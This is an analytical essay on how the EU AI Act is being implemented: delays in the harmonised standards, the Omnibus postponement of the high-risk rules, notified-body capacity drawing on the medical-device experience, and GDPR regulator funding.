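A provider that follows a standard is presumed to conform only once the Commission has checked the standard against the Act and cited it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as shifting the burden of proof to the authorities. An annex to each standard lists the legal requirements its clauses cover, and the presumption applies only to those requirements. Using a standard is voluntary, but a provider that uses its own method must demonstrate that it meets the requirements.

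A good standard helps a regulator with few staff because an inspector can compare a file with a list of clauses instead of arguing about the word "appropriate". If the standard were lax, the inspector would have to show that a company had broken the law even though it had met the standard. Parliament and member states can object to a standard after its citation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the reference, but this is a slow way to deal with a single bad product.

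Standards also affect who checks that a system complies. Until the harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications are complete, a provider of a high-risk biometric system must hire a notified body to assess it, and few notified bodies are available.

### The committee and who pays for its members' time

CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in June 2021. The Commission sent them its first formal request for AI standards in May 2023, before Parliament and the Council had agreed on the text of the Act, and set a deadline of 30 April 2025. It replaced the request in 2025 to match the final law. The request covers ten subjects: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

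Experts join the committee through their national standards body and draft the text in working groups. The Commission reads each draft before the national bodies open it to public comment and vote on it. The working group then answers the comments, and the finished text goes back to the Commission for assessment. Seven Commission officials observe the committee, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They advise on the law but don't vote or draft text.

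Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that large technology companies were over-represented on the committee. The Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the experts, according to a spring 2025 survey answered by 146 of 195 eligible members and observers. Outsiders can't check either claim because the committee's online platform shows which national body appointed an expert but not who employs them, and the code of conduct restricts members from revealing one another's affiliations.

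The survey would be weak evidence of balance even if everyone had answered it. "Independent" experts can include consultants, and the campaign group wanted consultants to disclose their clients. A head count also gives a company's full-time standards specialist the same weight as a volunteer who attends once a month.

The standards system relies mostly on employers to pay for their experts' time. A large company can make standards part of someone's job, while a start-up with fifteen staff loses an engineer for days at a time. In early 2026, the drafts on data and bias alone took up a three-day workshop in Delft, and the quality management draft needed a five-day meeting in London. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that by March 2025 the committee had issued a health and safety paper on managing experts' stress from heavy workloads.

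The EU does pay for some participation. It gives these four organisations the following sums, on average, each year for their work on all European standards, of which AI is a small part.

| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grant per year | Role in JTC 21 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small Business Standards | Small firms | €1.65 million | Leads the working group on risk, quality management and conformity assessment |
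| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |

StandICT.eu, an EU programme for experts in information technology standards, has paid more than €7 million to over 900 people, an average of less than €8,000 each. The Commission also gives grants to CEN and CENELEC to develop AI standards, and this money can pay for outside experts.

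Small firms and consumers are therefore represented, and a small-business organisation runs the working group that handles three of the most important drafts. But a few people from each organisation have to cover many long documents on behalf of millions of firms and consumers. The Commission says EU grants offset most of these organisations' costs, but acknowledges that the length of the process, the expense of taking part and a shortage of skills still hinder them.

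The EU made a central part of its law depend on the committee's labour, which it mostly doesn't pay for and had little power to speed up. By the strict definition, this work is not an unfunded mandate, since CEN and CENELEC could have refused the request.

Standards bodies finance themselves by selling the finished documents, which also limits what the public can see. Euronews (2024) reported that the EU's highest court had found an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission interprets this ruling as covering standards only after it has cited them, and says it must refuse access to preparatory papers, partly because disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission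 properly reviews the substance of standards, but urged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

### Why the standards were late and how far they had got

In February 2025, two months before the April deadline, a dozen Commission and research-centre officials reviewed all the draft standards. They found faults that were basic for that stage, in how detailed the requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each one covered. In April, the committee expected its drafts to begin public consultation over the summer.

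Adopting existing international standards was an obvious way to save time, but the Commission rejected one of them, ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management systems, as a basis for the Act's quality management duty because its aim and concept of risk differed too much from the Act's. The standard helps an organisation manage AI in pursuit of its own objectives, whereas the Act is about harm to other people. The committee had more success with an international draft on logging, which it expects to cover at least part of the Act's record-keeping duty if the Commission approves.

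In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called an exceptional package of measures. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set out a plan for a small group of experts to finish the six most delayed drafts, with the standards available by the last quarter of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* reports that the Commission called for urgent delivery of the "long-overdue" standards at the committee's plenary in Copenhagen the following month.

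The quality management standard, the most advanced draft, failed its first vote in January 2026 on both the number of countries in favour and their share of the population. The vote drew 1,288 comments. After revisions, CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July as EN 18286. It took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

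Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's standards authority, has the most recent full list of the other standards. The list dates from July, so some drafts may have advanced since. The prefix "pr" marks a draft.

| Subject | Standard | February 2026 | Latest published status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Failed its first vote | Harmonised standard since 14 October |
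| Risk management | prEN 18228 | With the Commission, before public comment | Draft in July |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Under revision | Draft in July |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under revision | Draft in July |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | prEN 18229 | With the Commission, before public comment | Draft in July, split into three parts |
| Accuracy and robustness | Then a part of prEN 18229 | About to go to the Commission | Not on the July list |
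| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | No report | Draft in July |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | No report | Draft in July |

The July list includes only major standards and numbers the parts of prEN 18229 differently, so the accuracy draft may have a new number. It is not among the published standards either. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls the quality management standard a fundamental step towards compliance. That standard is useful, but it concerns how a company organises itself. A provider can now show that it has proper procedures for testing its recruitment tool, but it still has no harmonised standard for judging whether the tool is accurate enough.

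### How the EU postponed the high-risk rules

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed that the high-risk rules begin some months after it decided that standards or other support tools were available, with final dates in case it never made that decision. Parliament and the Council kept the final dates but dropped the link to the availability of standards and tools.

| Type of high-risk system | Original start | Commission's proposal | Adopted start |
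| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III (sensitive uses such as hiring and credit) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (regulated products such as medical devices) | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council approved the law on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU (2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original rules for Annex III systems would have taken effect. Companies had spent eight months not knowing whether they had to comply in August.

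The European Union explained in recital 40 of the Omnibus why it did not keep the August date. Standards, common specifications, alternative guidance and the national authorities were all late, and keeping the date would have risked a significant increase in costs. The EU also mentioned the danger that member states would interpret the rules differently.

The evidence for the cost argument was thin. The European Commission estimated that the whole Omnibus would save between €297 million and €433 million, a figure that includes changes unrelated to the delay. The Commission did no impact assessment, on the grounds that the amendments were technical and offered no policy options worth comparing. That is hard to accept for a sixteen-month delay, because there were at least two obvious alternatives, a shorter delay or a delay for only those duties that needed standards.

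### Whether the delay was justified

The Commission's case is strongest where a duty is vague and expensive to meet. A company that built its testing programme around its own reading of "appropriate" accuracy in 2026 might have to rebuild it when the standard appeared. The 27 national regulators could also each interpret the term differently, so a tool that passed in Spain could fail in Sweden. Small companies often cannot pay lawyers to manage this uncertainty, as large ones can. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, including Mistral and Helsing, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance.

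Critics answer that people affected by these systems went without the promised protection through no fault of their own. In a joint opinion of January 2026, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversee EU privacy law, expressed concern about the delay's effect on fundamental rights and suggested keeping the original date for some duties. Companies subject to the rules also have employees on the committee that writes the standards, and critics worry that these companies have little reason to hurry if late standards delay the rules.

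No one has shown that any company deliberately slowed the work, and the delay may have come from overworked experts, a changing legal text and an unfamiliar subject. But companies still have an incentive to delay, and the Commission's original proposal would have strengthened it, because each month of delay in the committee could have postponed their duties by another month, up to the final date. Fixed dates weaken this incentive but don't remove it, because the EU has now shown that it will move a date when the standards are not ready.

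The critics' best argument is that the delay covers some duties that don't depend on the missing standards. The EU postponed all of Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, including the duty on public bodies and some companies to assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it. The Commission did not ask the committee for a standard on this duty, and organisations already had a guide to these assessments, which the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published in December 2025, as ETUC reported. The delay also covers the duty on deployers to assign a competent person to oversee the system. A regulator would not need a technical standard to check whether an employer had done so.

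The late appointment of national authorities is a better reason for postponing these duties, because in some countries nobody would have been checking compliance. Even so, many organisations would have complied. The people affected still have some protection, since EU law on discrimination and data protection already applies to AI hiring tools, as do the AI Act's outright prohibitions. But providers do not yet have a duty to test and document their systems beforehand, and without it a rejected applicant may struggle to prove discrimination.

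### The grace period for systems already on the market

The delay is longer for systems that reach the market before the new dates. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on sale when the rules begin does not have to meet them unless its design changes significantly. The 2024 Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities but none for systems used by private companies.

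The Omnibus explained that if a provider has lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a type and model before the cut-off, the exemption lets it keep selling identical units afterwards with no additional obligations or certification. A company that sold a CV-screening tool to a single employer in November 2027 could therefore sell the same tool to 500 more in 2028.

Exempting existing products until they change significantly is a familiar approach for machines, where recalling every older model would be wasteful. For software, it rewards a company for releasing a product early and then leaving its design alone, even if a redesign would make the system fairer or more accurate. But AI products tend to change often, so many would lose the exemption within a year or two. How many depends on what counts as a significant change. The Commission has promised guidelines on the closely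 related idea of substantial modification. Without a clear definition, providers have an incentive to describe their updates as minor.

### The fallback that the Commission did not use

Article 41 of the AI Act allows the Commission to write its own technical rules, called common specifications, if the standards bodies refuse a request to write standards, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. A provider that doesn't follow them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent.

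By February 2026 the standards were ten months late, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning any common specifications. It valued the standards process because it reflects the state of the art and a consensus among industry and society, and preferred to support the committee and perhaps fill gaps with guidance. Guidance is quicker to write, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

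There are sensible reasons for this choice. A rival specification from the Commission might have led experts to stop volunteering, and companies might have had to adapt first to the specification and then to the standard. The Commission also had few people to do the work. Writing technical rules on ten subjects would have taken specialists from an AI Office that was already struggling to hire and had needed a dozen officials just to read and comment on the drafts.

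Still, the choice weakens the official explanation for the postponement. Recital 40 lists the "delayed availability" of common specifications among the reasons for moving the dates, although the Commission had decided not to write any. A specification for one or two subjects, such as logging or the reporting of accuracy, would have needed far fewer people than a complete set. It would also have put more pressure on the committee by showing that the Commission was willing and able to proceed without it.

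### What happens if the standards are late again

The high-risk rules now begin on fixed dates whether or not the standards exist. Under a non-binding recital, the Commission should have support measures in place in due time. Without a standard, a provider would have to work from the Act itself, choose its own tests and defend them to its national regulator.

Some violations would be clear even without a technical standard. A provider breaches Article 15 on any reading if it has no test results or omits its accuracy figures from the instructions. Cases against providers that had tested badly would be harder. A regulator would have to prove, without an agreed method, that the wrong measure or poor test data made the accuracy inappropriate, and an understaffed regulator would probably not pursue such cases. That part of the duty would then have little effect until a standard, a court ruling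 or a common specification clarified what it required.

For AI in regulated products, the Omnibus asks the Commission to request additional standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of product laws, such as the law on medical devices. These are to build on the AI Act's general harmonised standards, so the committees can't finish them until most of the general ones exist. Having the combined standards ready by August 2028 therefore depends on two rounds of standard-writing, and the first is already late.

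The quality management standard took eight and a half months to go from the end of public comment to citation in the Official Journal, which is a rough guide to the time other standards need. At that pace, a standard would have to finish public comment by mid-March 2027 to be available when the rules begin on 2 December 2027, and providers would have no time to apply it beforehand. A provider wanting a full year to prepare would have needed the standard at the beginning of December 2026. The remaining drafts might move faster, since the quality management draft had to recover from a failed vote, but several of them cover harder technical questions.

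The EU could also postpone the rules again, which would need another vote in Parliament and the Council. The last postponement took just over eight months from proposal to entry into force. At that pace, the Commission would have to propose another postponement by late March 2027 for it to take effect in time, around the time it becomes clear which standards will miss the date.

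## Notified bodies: medical devices and the AI Act

Some high-risk AI systems cannot go on sale until a notified body, such as the German company TÜV SÜD or the British group BSI, has examined them. A member state must first designate each body by checking its independence and skills and notifying the rest of the EU that it may carry out assessments. The AI Act requires new designations, even for companies that have assessed products for decades. The EU also required new designations for medical devices after 2017, and that experience explains much of the current worry about doing so for AI.

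### The Medical Device Regulation of 2017

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) was partly a response to a scandal in which a French company, Poly Implant Prothèse, filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone while TÜV Rheinland, a notified body, certified its quality system. The MDR required more clinical evidence from manufacturers and moved many products, including much medical software, into classes that need outside assessment. It also required every notified body to reapply for designation, and experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in inspecting them.

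The EU had thus increased the work and, for several years, cut the number of companies that could do it. Somewhat fewer than 60 bodies could certify devices under the older directives when the MDR passed. Applications for the new designation opened in November 2017, and BSI, the first body designated, needed about fourteen months. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by Team-NB, the European association of these bodies, counts 18 designated bodies at the end of 2020 and 52 at the end of 2025, roughly the old number eight years after applications opened.

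Capacity is even smaller than the count of 52 bodies suggests, because a few of them do much of the work. By the end of 2025, two of the association's 41 members had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules, while 33 had each issued fewer than 300.

Since 2023, the Commission has had every designated notified body surveyed. The Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026) gives the latest results. The table shows its running totals alongside Team-NB's counts of bodies.

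| Date | Designated bodies at the end of the previous year | MDR applications so far | MDR certificates so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2021 | 18 | 1,840 | 224 |
| April 2022 | 25 | 6,188 | 1,069 |
| March 2023 | 36 | 10,818 | 2,951 |
| February 2024 | 42 | 20,424 | 6,978 |
| February 2025 | 50 | 28,489 | 12,177 |
| February 2026 | 52 | 32,898 | 18,010 |

The backlog of applications probably runs to thousands. Subtracting certificates from applications gives almost 15,000, but the two columns don't count the same thing. Without the 9,724 applications that only asked for changes to existing certificates, there were about 23,200 applications, compared with only about 9,700 first-time certificates. The difference is around 13,500, or 12,500 after subtracting refused applications. The exact backlog is uncertain because manufacturers have also withdrawn an unknown number of applications,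 and one application can produce several certificates.

### What a certificate costs in time and money

A device maker usually needs a certificate for its quality system and, for riskier devices, a second one for the product itself. In February 2026, 62% of notified bodies said a quality-system certificate took 13 to 18 months from signing the contract. For both certificates together, 51% gave the same range and another 41% said it took longer. Manufacturers report longer waits than the bodies do. They also spend time before they apply, which 44% put at six to twelve months.

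The Austrian National Public Health Institute also asked 152 device makers about costs, and around 50 answered. The median company paid a notified body €32,500 for a first quality-system certificate and €50,000 for a product certificate. Including the company's own work, the total cost was €50,000 for the quality-system certificate and €100,000 for the product certificate. Keeping a product certificate valid cost a further €30,000 a year, of which €20,000 went to the notified body.

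These costs hardly depend on how many devices a company sells. A product certificate lasts five years, so €100,000 at the start and €30,000 a year come to about €250,000, or €50,000 a year. That adds €5 to the cost of each device if the company sells 10,000 a year, and €250 if it sells 200. The burden is therefore heaviest for small firms and for products for rare conditions. Small and medium-sized companies make up about 90% of notified bodies' 13,619 MDR clients.

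Almost half of the 152 manufacturers, 73 of them, had stopped selling some devices in the EU since 2021. The reason they mentioned most often, 46 times, was that the revenue did not justify the cost of getting the device approved again. Low sales came next with 37 mentions, and only one company mentioned recalls or safety concerns. Five of the 73 had withdrawn a device for a rare condition or another niche use. A study by the consultancy EY for the Commission, which RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (2026) summarises, found that more than half of device companies in the EU had cut their product range. (The IVDR is the MDR's sister law for laboratory tests.)

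Many of the companies that chose to answer these surveys probably had a grievance, and some of the products they withdrew were old and due to be replaced anyway. But the reasons the companies gave are consistent with the effect of fixed costs. Neither survey can show how many of the lost devices were unsafe, so the benefit of the stricter rules is much harder to measure than their cost.

### Whether assessors were really the bottleneck

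A shortage of notified bodies clearly delayed certification at first, when 18 to 25 of them had to serve a market with about 25,000 certificates still valid under the old directives. By 2026 the causes of delay were more mixed. According to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications* (2025), files spent 58% of the certification time with the manufacturer and 42% with the notified body.

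At the end of 2025, the Austrian National Public Health Institute found that 48 of the 52 notified bodies were taking new clients, and 48 had manufacturers asking to submit their technical files later than agreed. Only 14 said that more than half of the applications they received were complete. Bodies gave 524 reasons for refusing applications, and 30 of these were their own lack of resources.

Notified bodies supplied most of these figures and have an interest in blaming manufacturers, who complained of unanswered enquiries and unclear timetables. Still, the refusal figures and the bodies' openness to new clients suggest that by then adding assessors would not have been enough to clear the queue. Manufacturers lacked capacity too, and many had to produce clinical evidence for devices they had sold for decades without it.

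### The extensions and the 2025 revision

The MDR was due to apply from May 2020, with certificates under the old directives expiring by May 2024. The EU first moved the starting date to May 2021 because of the pandemic. By early 2023 it was clear that thousands of devices would lose their certificates before notified bodies could reassess them, so Parliament and the Council passed Regulation 2023/607. It let older devices in the highest-risk groups, such as most implants, stay on the market until December 2027, and other older devices until December 2028.

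To qualify for this extension, a manufacturer had to apply to a notified body by 26 May 2024 and sign a contract with one by 26 September. In the four months to June 2024, notified bodies received 5,563 applications, the largest increase in any such period of the survey. The share of manufacturers that needed a contract but had none fell from 20% in 2023 to 7% in 2025. The EU's postponement of the high-risk AI rules sets no comparable conditions, so providers can wait until late 2027 or 2028 to start.

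Even so, the transition is far from over. At the end of 2025, 22 bodies said that fewer than a quarter of their clients with old certificates had moved all the devices they wanted to keep, and none said that all of its clients had.

In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of the MDR and the IVDR that would replace the five-year limit on certificates with periodic reviews by notified bodies, in proportion to a device's risk. The Commission argues that the limit creates unnecessary cost and uncertainty (Taylor, 2026, *Notified bodies propose changes to Commission plan for risk-adaptive device surveillance*). A little evidence supports this. Among ten manufacturers that had renewed a quality-system certificate, the median reported total cost was €65,500, compared with €50,000 for a first certificate.

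*Notified body group raises safety concerns about targeted MDR, IVDR revision* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports Team-NB's objection that some of the lighter checks after sale could compromise patient safety. Team-NB's members earn fees from those checks, but they also see what manufacturers get wrong between certificates, so the objection is worth considering.

### How few AI systems need an outside assessor

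The AI Act repeats this arrangement for only a small part of the market, namely some biometric systems and some products that other laws already regulate.

| AI system | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| Tool that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers | The provider |
| Software that infers emotions from faces, where the Act permits it | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications |
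| Software that looks for tumours in scans | A notified body, under the MDR |
| Safety component in a toy | The manufacturer, if toy law allows it and harmonised standards or common specifications cover all the AI requirements; otherwise a notified body |

The toy example reflects a rule that the European Union clarified in the Omnibus. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the notified body if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer that adds AI to its product keeps that option only if it also follows standards or common specifications for every AI requirement. Most of the AI standards are unfinished, so nobody can use this route yet.

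The Omnibus narrowed the outside check in other ways. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. Machinery has moved to a separate list, so the Commission will write AI requirements into the EU's machinery law instead. Medical devices did not move, so their makers must meet both the AI Act and the medical device rules. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026), expects the AI requirements to move into the medical device rules during the current revision.

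The body that assesses a medical device will also assess its AI in the same procedure, so medical AI will get the most thorough examination of any AI in the EU. A hiring tool gets no such examination before sale, even if it rejects thousands of people a year. An earlier version of the Omnibus would have weakened the examination of medical AI by leaving out the references that let bodies examine the data used to train and test a system. BSI (2026) asked lawmakers to restore them, and the adopted text includes them.

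### How a company becomes a notified body

The rules on designation are in Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows them with the latest changes marked. A company goes through four steps to be designated.

1. It applies to the notifying authority in its own country. The application describes the assessments and the types of AI it wants to cover, and includes a certificate from the national accreditation body if the company has one.
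2. The authority checks that the company meets the Act's requirements. It must be independent of the providers it assesses, carry liability insurance, keep what it learns confidential and always have enough staff with experience of the relevant AI.
3. The authority notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the company has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it doesn't.
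4. The Commission gives the new notified body a number and adds it to a public list, the NANDO database.

Each country decides who does the checking. In Germany, according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Notification*, the authorities that already do this for medical devices, radio equipment and other products also do it for AI unless lawmakers decide otherwise. The Bundesnetzagentur, a federal regulator, does it for radio equipment.

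The AI Act's procedure is formally less demanding than the one for medical devices, because experts from other countries do not have to join the inspection. But the authority needs people who can judge whether a company understands machine learning, and the AI Office, the AI companies and the notified bodies themselves are trying to hire the same specialists.

### What the Omnibus changed for notified bodies

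The Omnibus tries to speed up designation in three ways, one of which is a joint procedure. A company that wants a designation under both the AI Act and a product law can submit one application and go through one assessment. Bodies that already have a product designation can also use this procedure, and those that work under several product laws need to apply only once for AI. This could save a lot of work, because both designations require much the same documents on independence, insurance and management. But the joint procedure is available only where the product law provides for one, so it depends on changes to other legislation.

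Second, since 27 July 2026, a body designated under a product law on the AI Act's main list has been allowed to assess the AI in products covered by that law before it has an AI designation. Its authority must already have checked it against the AI Act's rules on independence and competence, and the body must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028.

The wording does not make clear when this power ends. A recital says it lasts 18 months, which would end it in January 2028, about six months before the high-risk rules apply to these products. The article sets a deadline for applying but does not say that the power then expires. A body that applied in time and was still waiting in August 2028 could reasonably argue that it still has the power. Its clients might not want to rely on a certificate that a competitor or a court could question, so the Commission should clarify the end date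 well before then.

Third, a new Annex XIV lists 22 codes that define what each body may assess. Eleven stand for product laws and three for kinds of biometric system. The other eight stand for technologies, such as systems that process images, text or audio, generative AI, and emerging types including AI agents. A body would need the codes for medical devices and image processing to assess tumour-detection software.

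The designation codes, which set the kinds of system a notified body may assess, should stop a body with expertise only in tabular data from certifying a system that reads scans. They also leave fewer bodies able to assess each kind of system, when there are few to begin with. Under the MDR, which uses similar codes, the most common reason for refusing an application was that the device fell outside the body's designation, accounting for 30% of all reasons given. Few bodies may seek the codes for new technologies at first, and a start-up with an unusual product could struggle to find a body to assess it.

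### Whether there will be enough bodies

At a 2025 conference, a manager from the device maker Philips said that only 20 of Team-NB's 44 members wanted a designation under the AI Act, according to RAPS's *Experts discuss AI Act’s future and impact on medtech* (2025). A BSI manager on the same panel said that data scientists were scarce and expensive, which would raise assessment costs.

In October 2025, Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, warned the Commission that a shortage of notified bodies would jeopardise enforcement and delay new products (Taylor, 2025, *Notified bodies highlight issue that could 'massively hinder' AI regulation*). It asked for simpler staffing requirements, recognition of existing designations, and some form of reimbursement for the bodies' rising costs.

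Notified bodies, like the standards bodies, take on this work voluntarily, so its cost is not strictly an unfunded mandate. They can also pass the cost on to their clients. The EU has placed the duty on providers and relies on a market to supply the assessors, which works only if the fees are attractive. If half of the present bodies stay out, their clients will have to change assessor or pay for two.

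Some member states were also behind in appointing the authorities that designate notified bodies, according to Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations*. Team-NB's *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) had already called the timetable tight that April. In November 2025, the European Commission promised guidelines on designation in its Omnibus proposal. BVMed, a German association of device makers, asked for at least 24 more months in *Simplification* (2025), and the Omnibus gave medical devices 12.

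After lawmakers agreed on the Omnibus, Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence* predicted a "failed implementation" for medical devices. It argued that designation could not begin until the EU and the member states adopted further implementing rules, perhaps in early 2027, and that legislators had let almost two years pass largely unused. If that timetable is right, NANDO should list no medical-device body with a full AI Act designation at the end of 2026, more than two years after the Act came into force.

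The experience with medical devices allows a rough forecast. If applications open in January 2027 and the quickest body again needs 14 months, it would be designated in March 2028. A certificate that then took 13 to 18 months would arrive between April and September 2029, well after the rules begin to apply in August 2028.

That is too pessimistic for most medical devices. Notified bodies can already use their interim power, and adding the AI Act's requirements to the assessment of a device they know should take less time than issuing a new certificate. The queue should also consist mainly of new and redesigned products, because systems already on sale have a grace period. These include the products that might benefit patients most, and their makers are the least able to wait.

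Biometric systems have a tighter schedule. Their rules begin in December 2027, and the interim power does not help because no product law covers them. If the standards are incomplete and no body has the right code by then, a company with a new face-recognition system for private customers could not lawfully sell it in the EU. For police and immigration systems, which the market surveillance authority assesses itself, the bottleneck would be that authority's staff.

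### When the client pays the assessor

The manufacturer chooses and pays its notified body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. At median fees, a product certificate brings in €50,000 at the start and €20,000 a year afterwards, or about €150,000 over five years. A strict body risks losing that income to a competitor. Aircraft certification has a related problem because manufacturers' own employees do part of the regulator's checking.

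The breast implant case shows how little an assessor paid by its client may check. TÜV Rheinland audited the company's quality system but did not test the implants, and it announced its visits in advance. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty under the old directive to make unannounced visits or examine devices, although they had to act on signs of a problem. The MDR now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years. The AI Act requires periodic audits of the provider's quality system but does not require them to be unannounced.

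Notified bodies also have reasons to be strict. A national authority can suspend or withdraw a body's designation, and with it the income from all its clients, about 260 for the average MDR body. Shopping around for a lenient body is harder because a provider cannot submit the same application to two bodies at once, and bodies must tell one another about certificates they have refused. Team-NB also has a code of conduct, though its members write it.

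Refusal rates don't settle the question. Notified bodies have refused 989 of about 32,000 MDR applications, around 3%, but most of these refusals came at the start because an application was incomplete or went to the wrong body. When a device has real faults, the notified body tends to ask the manufacturer for more evidence until the device passes or the manufacturer gives up.

The best evidence that payment matters comes from pollution auditing. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013, some factories continued to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. For others, the researchers assigned an auditor at random, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. The assigned auditors were much less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limits,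 and the factories they audited then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show that payment alone corrupts auditors. Pollution readings are also easier to repeat than judgements about clinical evidence. Random assignment would be difficult in the EU while only a few bodies have the right codes for a given system. It would be easier for notifying authorities, which already monitor the bodies they designate, to have independent experts re-examine a sample of certified systems each year. That would cost public money, which the present arrangement was designed to avoid.

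### Whether AI tools can speed up assessment

Notified bodies and manufacturers already use AI in this work, according to RAPS's *AI for conformity assessments*, a report from a November 2026 conference in Barcelona. RAPS's *Experts* summarises another panel there, where speakers said that specialised tools save device companies time and money but still need experts in control.

The possible saving depends on whose work the tools speed up. If a certificate takes 16 months and the notified body accounts for 42% of that, its share is a little under seven months. Halving that share would bring the total down to just under 13 months. Halving the manufacturer's share would save more, about four and a half months, and may be easier. Current models are good at comparing a long file with a list of requirements, so a company could find missing documents before it applied. Most bodies report that at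 least half of their files arrive incomplete, so this check alone would prevent many rounds of questions.

The remaining judgements are the hard ones, such as whether a clinical study supports the manufacturer's claims or whether the test data represent the patients who will be scanned. At the end of 2025 notified bodies had about 4,900 full-time-equivalent staff working on assessments, of whom only 854 had clinical expertise. If tools deliver finished files faster, those people could become the new bottleneck.

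AI also makes it easier for a weak applicant to write a file that looks as good as a strong applicant's. Assessors would then learn less from the documents and need to spend more time testing the system itself. The AI Act allows a notified body to demand more tests or run its own, but only a body with the necessary engineers, data and computing power can use that right.

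## National regulators: data protection law and the AI Act

Because providers check most high-risk systems themselves, national regulators are the only outsiders likely to examine them. The AI Act requires governments to give those regulators adequate resources. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has a similar requirement. It has applied since May 2018 and relies on a data protection authority in each country. Eight years of GDPR enforcement are the best available guide to what such a requirement achieves.

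### A legal duty to fund the regulator

Article 52(4) of the GDPR requires member states to give their data protection authorities the people, technology, money and premises they need to do their job effectively. This is slightly firmer than Article 70 of the AI Act because it ties the resources to effective performance. It is also meant to protect the authorities' independence, since a government that can't dismiss a regulator can still underfund it. But the GDPR doesn't set an amount either, and the government that decides an authority's budget also runs ministries that the authority supervises.

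*GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, found that gaps in data protection authorities' money and staff had not narrowed enough in the previous 10 to 15 years. The agency drew on its reports from 2010 and 2014 and on 70 confidential interviews, held in 2022 and 2023, with heads and officials of authorities in all 27 EU member states. It did not check the interviewees' statements. Heads of public bodies rarely say they have enough money, so the interviews alone would be weak evidence of a shortage.

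Surveys by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the national authorities coordinate their work, have produced similar results but have the same bias. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, only 18% of authorities considered their 2021 budget sufficient and 14% thought they had enough staff. The next round, covered in Global Data Review's *Three quarters of data protection authorities report insufficient funding* (2022), suggests at most a small improvement.

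Drawing on interviews, FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* explains that authorities short of staff often put complaints ahead of everything else. Complaints arrive every day and the law obliges authorities to deal with them, while nobody presses them to start inspections. They therefore mostly see the problems that people notice. This would be a serious weakness under the AI Act, because a rejected job applicant usually doesn't know that software ranked the applications.

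The shortage is also uneven, and FRA found that newer authorities and those in smaller countries had the greatest difficulty. Germany's eighteen data protection authorities had a combined €94.8 million in 2021. In 2020, half of Europe's regulators received less than €5 million each, according to research by Brave reported in The Irish Times' *Data protection offices need proper resources now more than ever*. Brave, whose web browser competes with Google's, had a commercial interest in stricter enforcement, but the budgets are public.

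### The one-stop shop and Ireland's caseload

A company that operates across the EU deals mainly with one data protection authority, under a rule known as the one-stop shop.

1. Someone complains to the authority in their own country. If the case crosses borders, the authorities identify a lead authority, which is the one in the country where the company has its main EU establishment.
2. The lead authority investigates and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
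3. Those authorities have four weeks to object.
4. If the lead authority and the objectors can't agree, the EDPB settles the dispute with a binding decision.

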